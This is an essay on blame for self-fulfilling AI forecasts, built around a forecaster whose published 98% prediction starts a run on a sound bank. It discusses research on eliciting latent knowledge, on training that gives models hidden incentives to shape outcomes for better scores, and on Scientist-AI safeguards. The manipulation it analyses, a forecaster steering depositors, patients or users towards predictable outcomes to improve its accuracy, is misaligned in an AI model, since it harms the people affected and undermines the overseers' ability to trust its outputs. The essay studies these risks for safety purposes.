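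After reading the note, the editor no longer has that excuse, because they know that publishing the number means starting a run. The note also includes the harmless alternative. A shorter note, warning only that publication would raise the risk, might leave an editor thinking that 98% was the only accurate number available. The note doesn't include the moral significance, but an editor already knows that ruining a sound bank is bad.

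It is a poor excuse for the editor to say that nobody can really know whether a machine's warning is true. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who buys arsenic to poison his wife. The chemist is notorious for selling sugar instead, but this time it is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman didn't strictly know what he was putting in her tea, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist, but he is as much to blame as if he had known. Some philosophers go further and hold that believing there is a real risk of doing wrong can be enough to meet the knowledge condition for blame. On their view, an editor who only half believed the note would still meet it.

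The case is a little harder if an editor reads the note on Monday, forgets it, and publishes on Thursday. Philosophers who think blame requires a conscious belief at the moment of action would excuse this editor, at least for publishing. Their opponents reply that most people would blame a babysitter who forgot a child's allergy and served the wrong food. They add that if only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame by deliberately not thinking about what they were doing.

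### When nobody asks

In the next version, the forecaster would output the same note if asked, but nobody asks. The editor doesn't know about the run, and the editor's blame depends on whether that ignorance is itself a fault.

The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of something they later need to know. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) adapts one of Smith's examples. Anne, a trainee lifeguard, slips out of a class for ten minutes to smoke, knowing she might miss something important. She misses the lesson on reviving infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and uses the adult method, and the infant dies. Anne did her best at the pool, but she is to blame for not knowing how to revive an infant.

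A person can be blameless for not knowing something they could have found out. In Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), Ed strays onto private land while walking through some woods. He had watched for signs but missed them, and he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office before he set out. Rosen thinks Ed may well be blameless, because morality requires ordinary prudence, not doing everything in one's power to reduce every risk.

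So people don't have a duty to check something just because they can. But the editor could have avoided ruining a bank by typing a question, whereas Ed would have had to visit an office to avoid walking across somebody's land. If the question takes ten seconds, asking it about all 48,000 of the service's forecasts each year would take about 133 hours and could prevent nearly five needless bank runs. Asking it only about alarming forecasts would take much less time, and a programmer could automate the question.

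The ease of asking a question isn't enough to create a duty to ask it either. An editor could put endless ten-second questions to a forecaster, such as whether a forecast will affect the price of copper, and nobody can have a duty to ask them all. The editor needs some reason to think a question is worth asking. Anyone who publishes forecasts of bank failures has a reason to ask whether a forecast will cause harm, since bank runs are the textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. So an editor does seem to have a duty to ask a quick question if the possible harm is serious and a reasonably careful person in that job would think of it. The editor must also know that the forecaster can answer it. If the developers built that ability in and never told the news service, the fault is mostly theirs.

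This makes the duty depend on the equipment people have, which may seem odd. Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified belief in a digital age*, defend a similar idea about internet services that secretly filter information. They argue that what people must do to check whether their information is biased or incomplete depends partly on the technology available to them. Ed would have a weaker excuse if his phone could show him the boundary as he walked.

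A well-known argument might still excuse the editor. If John is to blame for starting the treadmill, he must be to blame for not knowing what the button did. Perhaps he is, because he threw away the fitness centre's instruction booklet without reading it. But if he didn't realise that throwing it away was wrong, he acted in ignorance then too, and we have to look further back for a fault. Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and others conclude that people are to blame for wrongs they do in ignorance only if the ignorance traces back to something they did while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts are probably rare, so most people who do wrong out of ignorance would have an excuse. Anne might not, since she knowingly took a risk, but an editor who never thought of asking would.

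If this argument is right, the analyst may have been the only person in the story who deserved blame, and the news service replaced the analyst with a machine. The gap would then be very large, but it would not be specific to AI, because careless pilots, doctors and parents would escape blame by the same argument.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think the argument goes wrong, but they disagree about where. William FitzPatrick replies that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or lack of curiosity, even if they never saw these as faults. His example is Mr. Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are "permissibly aggressive". Neil Levy objects that someone like Potter sees no reason to question his own views, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to. That objection has some force against blaming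 people for their deepest moral beliefs, but much less against blaming an editor, who needed only enough curiosity, not a new moral outlook, to wonder why a bank with healthy accounts had a 98% chance of failing.

### To blame for not asking, or for the bank?

Even if the editor is to blame for not asking, it doesn't follow that the editor is to blame for the bank's failure. Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) distinguishes three positions on this, and the size of the gap is different under each.

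On the conservative position, culpable ignorance is no excuse. An editor who should have asked is as much to blame for the bank's failure as one who knew, so none of the analyst's share of the blame is missing. On the moderate position, culpable ignorance is a partial excuse, so part of that share is missing. On the liberal position, it is a full excuse, so the editor is to blame for not asking, but nobody is to blame for the bank's failure.

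Smith argued in 1983 that the conservative and moderate positions could be defended only if luck affects how much blame a person deserves. For example, two editors might both neglect to ask. One publishes a harmless forecast, and the other publishes one that ruins a bank. They were equally careless, so if the second deserves more blame, it is because of bad luck. Smith has since come to think that no argument supports either position.

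Goodrich defends the moderate view. Smith's liberal says that Anne can't be to blame for the infant's death because she was trying to save the child and did not act from a bad motive at the pool. Goodrich replies that someone who does wrong is culpable unless they have an excuse. Anne's good intentions matter only as a possible excuse, and one can consider more than what happened at the pool when judging that excuse.

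The moderate position also fits most people's judgements better. They blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely, but less than a murderer. If they are right, an editor who carelessly failed to ask bears some blame for the bank's failure, though less than the analyst would have borne.

Blaming the news service could recover the rest, but only if the service counts as having known about the run. A person can believe something without having it in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls such beliefs dispositional, meaning they would become conscious under certain conditions. The forecaster's estimate is available to the service in a rather similar way, since somebody could learn it by asking one question.

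There is a fair argument that the service knew about the run, provided it operates the forecaster itself, because the estimate of the run was the reason it published 98% and not some other number. A company doesn't believe everything in its library, but an unread book has no effect on what the company does, and this estimate did. Even then, the service never weighed the run against anything, because nobody there was aware of it. Its fault still seems closer to gross carelessness than to the analyst's fault.

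### When nobody can extract it

Asking the forecaster is useful only if its answer reflects what it calculated. Safety researchers call the problem of ensuring this "eliciting latent knowledge", and nobody has a general solution.

The difficulty is that developers train a model by comparing its outputs with right answers and adjusting it to reduce the difference. This works for bank failures, because everyone can see at the end of each month which banks have failed. To train the forecaster in the same way to explain its numbers, the developers would need to know the right explanations, and they don't. They could reward explanations that seem right to them, but a false explanation that a well-informed person would find plausible, such as a shortfall in the bank's accounts, could then earn as much reward as the true one. Plausible explanations differ from true ones mainly in the cases that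 people can't check, which are the cases where they need the forecaster's help.

Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem. An engineer can search for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the forecaster expects a run, but the search requires known examples of runs that a forecast caused, and there are few. A pattern that fits them might correspond to something else, such as alarming forecasts in general.

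In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) discuss this as an objection to their proposal for an honest predictor that can forecast the effects of its own outputs. Their partial answer is to have the model reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and to penalise it in training if the probabilities it gives those statements are inconsistent. People should then be able to inspect whatever the model can put into words. But they concede that the problem "is not fully resolved", because the model might contain representations that are never expressed in words.

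They also argue that their safety guarantee doesn't depend on a complete solution. It concerns harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers from a model, which they think their training is very unlikely to produce. Even if they are right, the guarantee does little for the bank, because a single correct forecast is enough to ruin it.

If nobody can extract the estimate of the run, it is hard to see how it could count as anyone's knowledge, including the news service's. A person's immune system may respond to an infection days before the person feels ill, but nobody would say that the person knew about the infection and went to work anyway. The information was in the person's body, but it couldn't have played any part in the decision.

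This gives deployers a bad incentive. A news service whose forecaster answers questions can be at fault for not asking, so a service that wanted an excuse might prefer a forecaster that can't answer. The idea of a benighting act solves part of this problem. If the service could have chosen a forecaster that answers questions, choosing one that can't is like skipping the lesson on infants, and the service is at fault for its later ignorance. But if no developer can yet build a forecaster whose answers people can rely on, the only alternative is to do without one. Whether the service is at fault then depends on whether the benefits of its forecasts justified the risk.

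The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) argues that companies that deploy a model can no longer excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what it was doing, because they usually control its goals, its safeguards and how staff monitor it. That is right about general ignorance, since a service that publishes numbers it can't explain knows that something alarming may be behind them. But philosophers disagree about whether such general awareness is enough for blame. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think a person must have foreseen the kind of event that happened, so John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he realised that she might break it. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough to realise that someone might get hurt. On their view, an editor who knows that forecasts sometimes cause runs may be to blame for this one.

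Staff who can't extract anything about the run from the forecaster are in much the same position as if it had no representation of the run at all. They may not even be able to tell whether there is anything to extract. The forecaster's number is a poor clue, because repeated retraining can also raise the numbers of a forecaster that has no such representation.

This weakens the argument for unassigned blame, which relied on the forecaster having made the same calculation as the analyst. If nobody could access the forecaster's calculation, it didn't change what anyone could have done, and it's not obvious why it should leave more blame unassigned than if the forecaster had calculated nothing. In both cases, the people involved are to blame only if they could have discovered the danger without the forecaster's help.

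### The police captains

People usually discover that a forecaster is going wrong by comparing its forecasts with what happened. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens) has a story about why this fails.

Two police captains work in a city that has hired data scientists to predict each day where crime will be high. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. Captain Rotation keeps the number of officers in each place the same and uses the forecasts only to share the hardest patrols fairly. A software update has introduced a bug that nobody knows about, and the forecasts are now essentially random.

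After a month, Captain Rotation notices that the hotspots had no more crime than anywhere else. She can tell that something is wrong and complain to the data scientists. Captain Deployment sees nothing wrong, because her extra officers made more arrests and filed more reports, which raised the recorded crime rate wherever she sent them. If an area normally produces ten crime reports a month and extra patrols raise this to fifteen, her hotspots will show 50% more recorded crime than other areas, even though the hotspots are random. She will probably trust the forecasts more. If the data scientists add her figures to their training data, the next forecasts will point to the same areas.

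A third captain, Captain Avoidance, sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Recorded crime there falls, so the forecasts look wrong and she too has a reason to investigate. Of the three, only Captain Deployment changes the crime figures in a way that hides the bug.

King and Mertens call her error a process mistake, which means treating something as independent of one's own work when that work affects it. Such mistakes make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. If someone asks the data scientists to justify the high crime rate, they can reply that they only predicted it, and the captain can reply that she only relied on their prediction. Both would be sincere. Companies often make this worse by separating the people who build predictive models from the managers who use them, so that nobody oversees the whole process.

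The news service would have Captain Deployment's problem. Over five years, its forecaster might give about 24 sound banks a 98% chance of failure, and 23 or 24 of them would fail. An auditor who checked the outcomes would find the forecasts almost perfect. This matters for blame because a conscientious deployer would be expected to check a forecaster's record. Like Ed watching for signs, the service could take the normal precaution and still miss the danger.

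King and Mertens accept that Captain Deployment perhaps should have seen the problem coming, because it isn't hard to work out that more officers will record more crime. It is just as easy to see that predicting a bank's failure may frighten its depositors. Not foreseeing the harm is a better excuse when it is hard to see how the forecast would cause it.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine has the same problem, and van Amsterdam et al. have worked out mathematically when it arises. They study models that predict patients' outcomes and that doctors use to decide whom to treat. They measure accuracy by discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. For a model that predicts survival, discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who lives has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who dies. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing,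 and 1 is perfect.

In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients who are predicted by a model to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people it was helping most.

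Suppose, for illustration, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive for six months, and the model's discrimination score is about 0.60. If the hospital adopts the model and stops giving the fast group radiotherapy, only 30% of that group survive that long. That is 20 more deaths for every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model's score rises to 0.70. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model was working better.

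The proof covers a deliberately simple case. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, and doctors then treat only one of the two groups, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the group with the better outlook, the model's discrimination can't fall. But if the hospital used to treat everyone, the patients who lose the treatment are worse off. Simulations produced harmful models of this kind without unusually strong treatment effects, and in some cases discrimination rose by more than 0.1.

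Calibration, another common measure, would have revealed the problem with the cancer model. When a calibrated model gives patients a 50% chance of survival, about half of them survive. After the change, only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients, either because it didn't change anyone's treatment or because it changed treatment only where the treatment had no effect.

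The bank forecaster would pass a calibration check if the service published its forecasts, but not if the service kept them secret, because then only 5% of the banks given a 98% chance of failing would fail. Finding out whether a forecaster causes what it predicts requires comparing what happens with and without the published forecast.

Monitoring is harder still because a model can look inaccurate when its warnings lead to effective treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patients' blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. A hospital that judged models by accuracy alone might abandon this one and keep the one that harmed the cancer patients.

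Official guidance has been slow to deal with this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European medical regulators' monitoring plans concentrated on predictive performance. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance and usefulness. A developer could therefore follow the guideline without telling anyone whether a model influences what it predicts. That gives the developer some excuse, since ordinary prudence usually means following the guidelines, but the excuse gets weaker as more researchers publish such warnings.

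### Measuring the influence from outside

The most reliable test is a controlled experiment. Van Amsterdam et al. recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get access to a model, then compare patients' outcomes between those with access and those without. The comparison captures everything the model changes, whether or not anyone understands how. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard, but note that they are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a cheaper comparison for models that predict when treatment is pointless. Researchers could look at patients whose doctors never saw a prediction or treated them despite one.

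The news service could run a much simpler experiment by withholding some of its alarming forecasts about banks with healthy accounts and seeing whether those banks fail. If the first two banks each really had a 98% chance of failing within the month, the probability that both would survive is 1 in 2,500. The experiment carries some risk, because depositors at a bank that really was in trouble would miss a warning. But it requires no access to the forecaster's internal workings, and nobody has to start a bank run.

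Developers may also be able to use past records to learn how a forecast affects the outcome. In 2022, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proposed training a second model to predict the outcome from the facts about each case and the forecast that people received. Developers could then use the second model to predict what would happen to the same bank after a different forecast.

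A forecaster usually gives the same output for the same input. If every bank with a certain set of accounts gets a forecast of 60%, no similar bank ever gets 10%, and no one can tell from the records whether the accounts or the forecast caused the failures. More data of the same kind won't help. The paper identifies three situations in which the two effects can be separated. In one, the forecasts include some randomness, so similar banks get different numbers. In another, the forecaster is a much more complicated function of the facts than the real relationships are, so its outputs vary in ways the facts can't account for.

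The remaining situation is when forecasts come in steps, which suits the bank case well. Suppose the service rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10%. Two banks with almost identical accounts might get raw scores of 34.9% and 35.1%, and the service would publish 30% for one and 40% for the other. If banks just below 35% nearly always survive and banks just above it nearly always fail, the published number must explain the difference, because their accounts are almost the same.

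This method assumes that a forecast affects only the bank it is about, so it would be less reliable if a run on one bank frightened the customers of others. It also needs enough banks on both sides of the line and, most importantly, a record of what the service published about each bank and when. Keeping that record takes almost no effort, and a service that failed to keep it would be acting much like John when he threw away the booklet.

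## Who chooses when several forecasts would each come true

Even if the news service knows exactly how depositors will respond to any number it might publish, it still has two accurate forecasts to choose from, the harmless 5% and the ruinous 98%. The rule for choosing between them also determines what happens to the bank, so it is a natural place to look for the blame that would otherwise have fallen on an analyst.

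### The ruinous forecast gets the better score

Accuracy might seem to leave the choice open, since both forecasts are self-consistent. But they don't earn the same score. A common measure is squared error, which counts a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and squares it. Lower is better. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast p is p(1 − p):

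- for 5%, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- for 98%, 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

So the 98% forecast, which ruins the bank, has less than half the expected error of the 5% forecast, which spares it. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives a similar result, with expected penalties of about 0.10 and 0.20. This is because a bank in the middle of a run almost always fails, whereas in an ordinary month it has a one in twenty chance of failing.

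Harm doesn't enter into this calculation, and slightly different numbers would have reversed the result. If undisturbed banks failed only 1% of the time, the harmless forecast would be 1%, and it would win with an expected squared error of 0.0099. The two forecasts tie when the undisturbed risk is 2%, so selecting a forecaster for accuracy would spare banks below that level and start runs on banks that are above it but still safe.

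Oesterheld and colleagues proved that it can also favour a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even when people's reactions dampen the forecast's influence. For example, suppose the true chance of some event is 20% plus half of whatever the forecast says. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0% has an expected squared error of only 0.20, even though the event would then have a 20% chance of happening.

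### How a forecaster comes to be selected for its score

A forecaster that learns only from old records gains nothing in training by starting bank runs, because its forecasts can't change whether a bank failed ten years ago. The danger begins when somebody compares forecasters by how well they did after publication. Suppose the news service tries out two forecasters for a year, and they differ only when either of two forecasts would come true if published. In those cases, one forecaster gives the lower number and the other gives the higher. The one that gives the higher number scores better on banks like this one, so the service renews its contract. Nobody at the service wanted bank runs, and nobody told the developers to build a forecaster that caused them.

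*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a forecaster can, without anyone intending it, come to gain accuracy by changing the world. One is economic competition. Another is that a model may search through the possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model may also learn from purely historical data and then, after release, apply what it learned in a setting where it can influence the outcome.

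An early experiment showed how easily selection can have this effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if it exists but a learner behaves as if it didn't. In the paper's simplest test, a learner guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A learner that guesses high gives up some accuracy now for an easier task later.

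Learners with ordinary training almost never made the wrong guess that simplified the task. The researchers then added an outer loop, in which many learners trained side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replaced the worst fifth. They didn't change the measure of success, but with large populations the learners often began to make that guess. In a related test, one standard learning method behaved similarly in three of five runs without an outer loop.

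Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the learners' incentive to alter what they predict by moving them between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner made benefited its successor. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where the outer training loop made users' interests drift further, though only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. The models were tiny, and six years later the experiments are mainly of historical interest. But developers have had published evidence since 2020 that a routine change to training can create this incentive.

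In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin explains what is wrong with making a model more accurate by changing the people whose preferences it predicts. The paper discusses models that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. You can make such a model more accurate by changing the model or by changing the patients, and training for accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose model predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's choice would lower the model's accuracy score.

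Sharadin argues that it is wrong to shape people's preferences as a means to accuracy. Predictions may still affect what people want, since forbidding that would rule out using them at all. A similar distinction applies to the bank. If the service publishes a warning about a bank in real trouble and some depositors panic, the panic is a side effect. But if the service keeps a forecaster because of a record improved by bank runs that the forecaster itself caused, the depositors' losses were a means to its score. Sharadin concludes that before developers try a model on patients, they owe people an assurance that it has no incentive to shape preferences for the sake of accuracy, and adds that nobody yet knows how to provide one.

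Hudson's remedy is to score forecasters against each other. Suppose someone must choose between two actions, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of a good result. If a forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the person takes the first action, whose result is as hard to predict as a coin toss. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the person takes the second, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score improves from −0.69 to −0.56. Hudson removes this incentive by using two or more forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. A more predictable result then raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains by steering the person towards it.

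The editor could ask two rival forecasters how likely the bank is to fail if a high forecast is published and if a low one is. If both answered honestly, their scores would cancel out no matter which number the editor published. Hudson proves that this competition removes the incentive to steer the outcome, at least when the forecasters know the true probabilities. In toy experiments, it also undid manipulation that a model had already learned. The editor would still have to choose between 5% and 98%, and would be knowingly ruining the bank by publishing 98%.

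### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want training to ignore everything that happens after publication. Their design, the Scientist AI, has a Predictor that estimates probabilities and a separate program, the Scaffold, that decides what to release.

The Predictor gets consequence-invariant training. It learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in the process may reward, penalise, rank or select it because of the effects of deploying its answers. The developers can't even choose between two versions by checking which was more accurate after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. A news service that renewed contracts based on last year's accuracy would reintroduce the selection that the developers tried to avoid.

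The Predictor can still forecast its own effects. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the kind of question it would practise on: "How likely would this event be if you answered q?" For the bank, the right reply is 5% if q is 5% or 20%, and 98% if q is 60% or 98%. The Scaffold can then look for the self-consistent forecasts, which are the values of q that match the reply.

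Sometimes no forecast would come true, as when a regulator rescues every bank whose forecast chance of failure is 40% or more. The Scaffold can then choose the forecast with the smallest gap between it and the true chance once it is published. In this example it would publish 40%, and the true chance would be 5%, a gap of 35 points. Any lower forecast would be wrong by at least 58 points.

If several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold must choose between them by criteria that people have written down and audited. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one criterion, preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, which here is the 5% forecast. The design also has a Guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The odds of the bank failing are 1 to 19 without a forecast and 49 to 1 after a forecast of 98%. That is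 a 931-fold increase, so any sensible limit would block the 98% forecast.

Both safeguards work only if somebody has listed bank failures as a harm. Bengio and colleagues say that what counts as harm is a moral decision for people to make, and they don't try to settle it. Their examples include an AI system escaping human oversight and one actor gaining too much money or power. Designers who thought only about disasters on that scale could easily leave out a run on a single bank. The Guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being safe, and Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where it isn't need separate treatment.

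An audited rule can also leave the choice open. Their list of acceptable criteria includes the size of the mismatch, which is zero for both 5% and 98%. An auditor might approve a rule to release the forecast with the smallest mismatch without noticing that the two forecasts tie. The result would then depend on how the program searches. One simple method starts with a guess, uses the Predictor to estimate what would happen if the service published it, and takes that estimate as the next guess. The program arrives at 5% if it starts at 30%, but at 98% if it starts at 50%, which a programmer might choose because it looks neutral.

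### Is it an agent?

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on how much a system can do, how intelligent it is, and whether it favours some outcomes over others when all else is equal. The bank case comes close to meeting that last condition because the two forecasts would be equally correct but lead to very different outcomes, so it is a good place to look for hidden goals.

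*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions influenced the world differently. By this test, a mouse is an agent because it will go the other way if it learns that the cheese has moved. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

A blind forecaster is like the rock, because it would output the same number however depositors reacted. A forecaster that models its own influence is harder to classify. If the government insured all deposits, so that no forecast could start a run, this forecaster would change its output from 98% to 5%. That resembles the mouse changing direction, but it could also be like a thermometer reading changing with the temperature, since the insurance would make the 98% forecast false.

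A more revealing test would change the forecaster's influence while keeping both forecasts correct. Suppose undisturbed banks become safer, so that a low forecast now leads to a 1% chance of failure, while a forecast of 98% would still come true. If the forecaster switches from 98% to 1%, it is probably choosing the forecast that scores better, which is now the lower one, and Kenton and colleagues would call its influence on the bank goal-directed. A forecaster that stays at 98% shows no sign of steering towards predictable outcomes, although its forecast still ruins the bank.

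Kenton and colleagues also ask where the goal comes from. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat attached to it would carry on as before, but designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. They conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most models that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. On this view, a forecaster with fixed weights that favours predictable outcomes got this tendency from its training, which people designed and ran. That weakens the excuse that Sparrow's threshold of autonomy seemed to offer its developers.

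Consequence-invariant training is supposed to stop such tendencies from developing, and Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example. A number moves up or down by one at each step. Forecasting an upward move makes one more likely, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor biased towards 10 could forecast upward moves when the number is below 10 and downward moves when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it has to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. It can still pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the outcome having an equally likely counterpart, and a run on a sound bank doesn't seem to have one.

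The Scaffold may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the service asks for the bank's chance of survival instead of its chance of failure. Low forecasts would then cause the run, and the self-consistent forecasts would be 2% and 95%. A Scaffold that minimises harm would switch from the lower number to the higher one to keep the bank open, so it passes the test for agency. The program that always starts its search at 50% doesn't adapt, but it ruins the bank when the question is about failure. So agency in this sense is a poor guide to which system is dangerous. Even a mouse has this kind of agency, which is much weaker than moral agency.

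### Reporting a set of numbers

A rule that minimises harm suits the bank case because nobody whose interests should count benefits from a needless run. Elections are harder. If a published forecast drew voters towards whichever candidate it showed ahead, forecasts giving a candidate a 10% or a 90% chance of winning might be equally accurate. A Scaffold that chose the less harmful forecast would then help choose the winner.

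Fornasiere and colleagues mention in a footnote that a forecaster could instead choose without looking at the consequences, for instance by taking the prediction that is least committal about the future. If that means the forecast nearest to 50%, the service would publish 5% about our bank and spare it. But for a safer bank, with an undisturbed risk of 1%, the service would publish 98%, because 98% is nearer to 50% than 1% is, and the forecast would very likely bring the bank down.

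Heitzig (2026) makes a more elaborate proposal in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. A founder asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% would prove accurate once announced, and so would a forecast of 90%. A forecast of 80% would too, but it is unstable, because an oracle that started from a slightly different number and kept revising its answer would move away from 80%. Whichever number the oracle announces, it makes a decision about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

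Heitzig objects to asking the oracle about a world in which nobody reads its answer, because the founder will read it. In the worked example, the founder's chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, but falls to about 31% if it announces 40%.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of numbers. Requiring only that the set contain the true chance after the set is published isn't enough. A set containing only 10% would meet this requirement, and so would a set containing only 90%, which leaves the original choice between the two. The whole range from 0% to 100% would also meet it, but would give the founder no information.

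So Heitzig uses a stricter condition. People who hear a set may narrow it down and act on the part they find most convincing. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people doing this. If f(C′) is the true chance when people act on the set C′, the condition on the reported set C is:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The smaller sets C′ include the empty set, which stands for the oracle giving no answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set meeting the condition always exists. One finds it by starting with the chance if the oracle says nothing, adding the chance that would result if people heard that number, and repeating this with each new number until nothing new appears. Sometimes this takes infinitely many steps, and one also has to add the values that the sequence approaches.

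The method is easy to apply to the bank. If the service publishes nothing, the chance of failure is 5%, and if it publishes 5%, the chance is still 5%. The smallest set therefore contains only 5%, so the service publishes that and the bank probably survives, even though nobody told the system that bank failures are bad. Rewording the question doesn't change this outcome. If the question were about survival, the same method would give a 95% chance, whereas a simpler rule of always publishing the lowest self-consistent number would give 2% and start the run.

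The founder's smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the method starts from what would happen without an answer, and repeated revisions lead from there down to 10%. Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, which reports the smallest set that also includes every self-consistent number. For the founder, that is the whole range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which is better.

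She has about a 22% chance of success if the oracle announces the smallest set and about 41% if it announces the wider one, according to Heitzig's formula for how she reacts. Both rules are fixed in advance and leave the oracle nothing to choose, but the person who picked the smallest-set rule has roughly halved her chances.

The choice of rule can also affect whether the bank survives. The second rule requires the report to include both 5% and 98%. If depositors who read "5% or 98%" withdraw their money to be safe, the run happens anyway. The table shows what the service would publish under each rule if depositors react this way, both for our bank and for a safer one with an undisturbed risk of 1%.

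| Selection rule | Bank with a 5% risk | Bank with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected squared error | 98%, bank ruined | 1%, bank spared |
| Forecast nearest to 50% | 5%, bank spared | 98%, bank ruined |
| Search that starts at 50% | 98%, bank ruined | 98%, bank ruined |
| Lowest predicted harm | 5%, bank spared | 1%, bank spared |
| Heitzig's smallest set | 5%, bank spared | 1%, bank spared |
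| Heitzig's wider set | 5% and 98%, bank ruined | 1% and 98%, bank ruined |

Heitzig suggests the smallest set as a tie-breaking rule for the Scientist AI's Scaffold, but notes that a Scaffold releases a single output, not a set. This rule does well in the table because a sound bank is safe when nobody says anything about it. If depositors were already about to run and only a reassuring forecast could stop them, the smallest set would include the disaster.

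### When people write the rule

Someone who writes a selection rule makes the analyst's choice in advance, for every case the rule covers. Suppose a developer programs the Scaffold to release whichever self-consistent forecast has the best expected score. The developer has never heard of this bank, but that is no better an excuse than not knowing the victim is for someone who fires into a crowd. If the developer has done the calculation and knows that the rule will start a run on every bank like this one, leaving it in place is much closer to the analyst's fault than to carelessness. A developer who never did the calculation, which takes about a minute, is only careless.

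Heitzig's rules remove the oracle's discretion, but somebody still has to decide which rule to use and for which questions, so a designer who chooses one can't attribute that decision to the mathematics. Choosing the wider set would be reasonable for a founder who wants to know what is possible, but reckless for a bank if the designer expects depositors to withdraw their money when they see the higher number.

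A rule that minimises harm seems clearly right for banks, and the people who define harm then take on most of the responsibility. If they forgot about bank runs, they were careless, and so perhaps was the auditor who approved their list of harms. The Scaffold also makes such failures easier to investigate. It has to query the Predictor about several numbers to compare forecasts, so investigators could see from a log of the answers that 5% was available and harmless. This works only if the answers are accurate, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this is still an open problem.

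A forecaster's tendency to start runs may come from a training incentive rather than a rule that someone wrote. Given what researchers have published since 2020, developers are still at fault if they keep the forecasters with the best records without checking whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. The news service that compared two forecasters for a year shares the fault if it had reason to suspect that forecasts could cause runs.

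Developers can be at fault for releasing a forecaster without an assurance that, by Sharadin's account, nobody knows how to give, because they don't have to release it. For patients, Sharadin concludes that the trials should wait. The case for waiting is somewhat weaker for bank forecasts, because a false sense of security can also do damage, but developers could at least leave out banks for which two forecasts would each come true.

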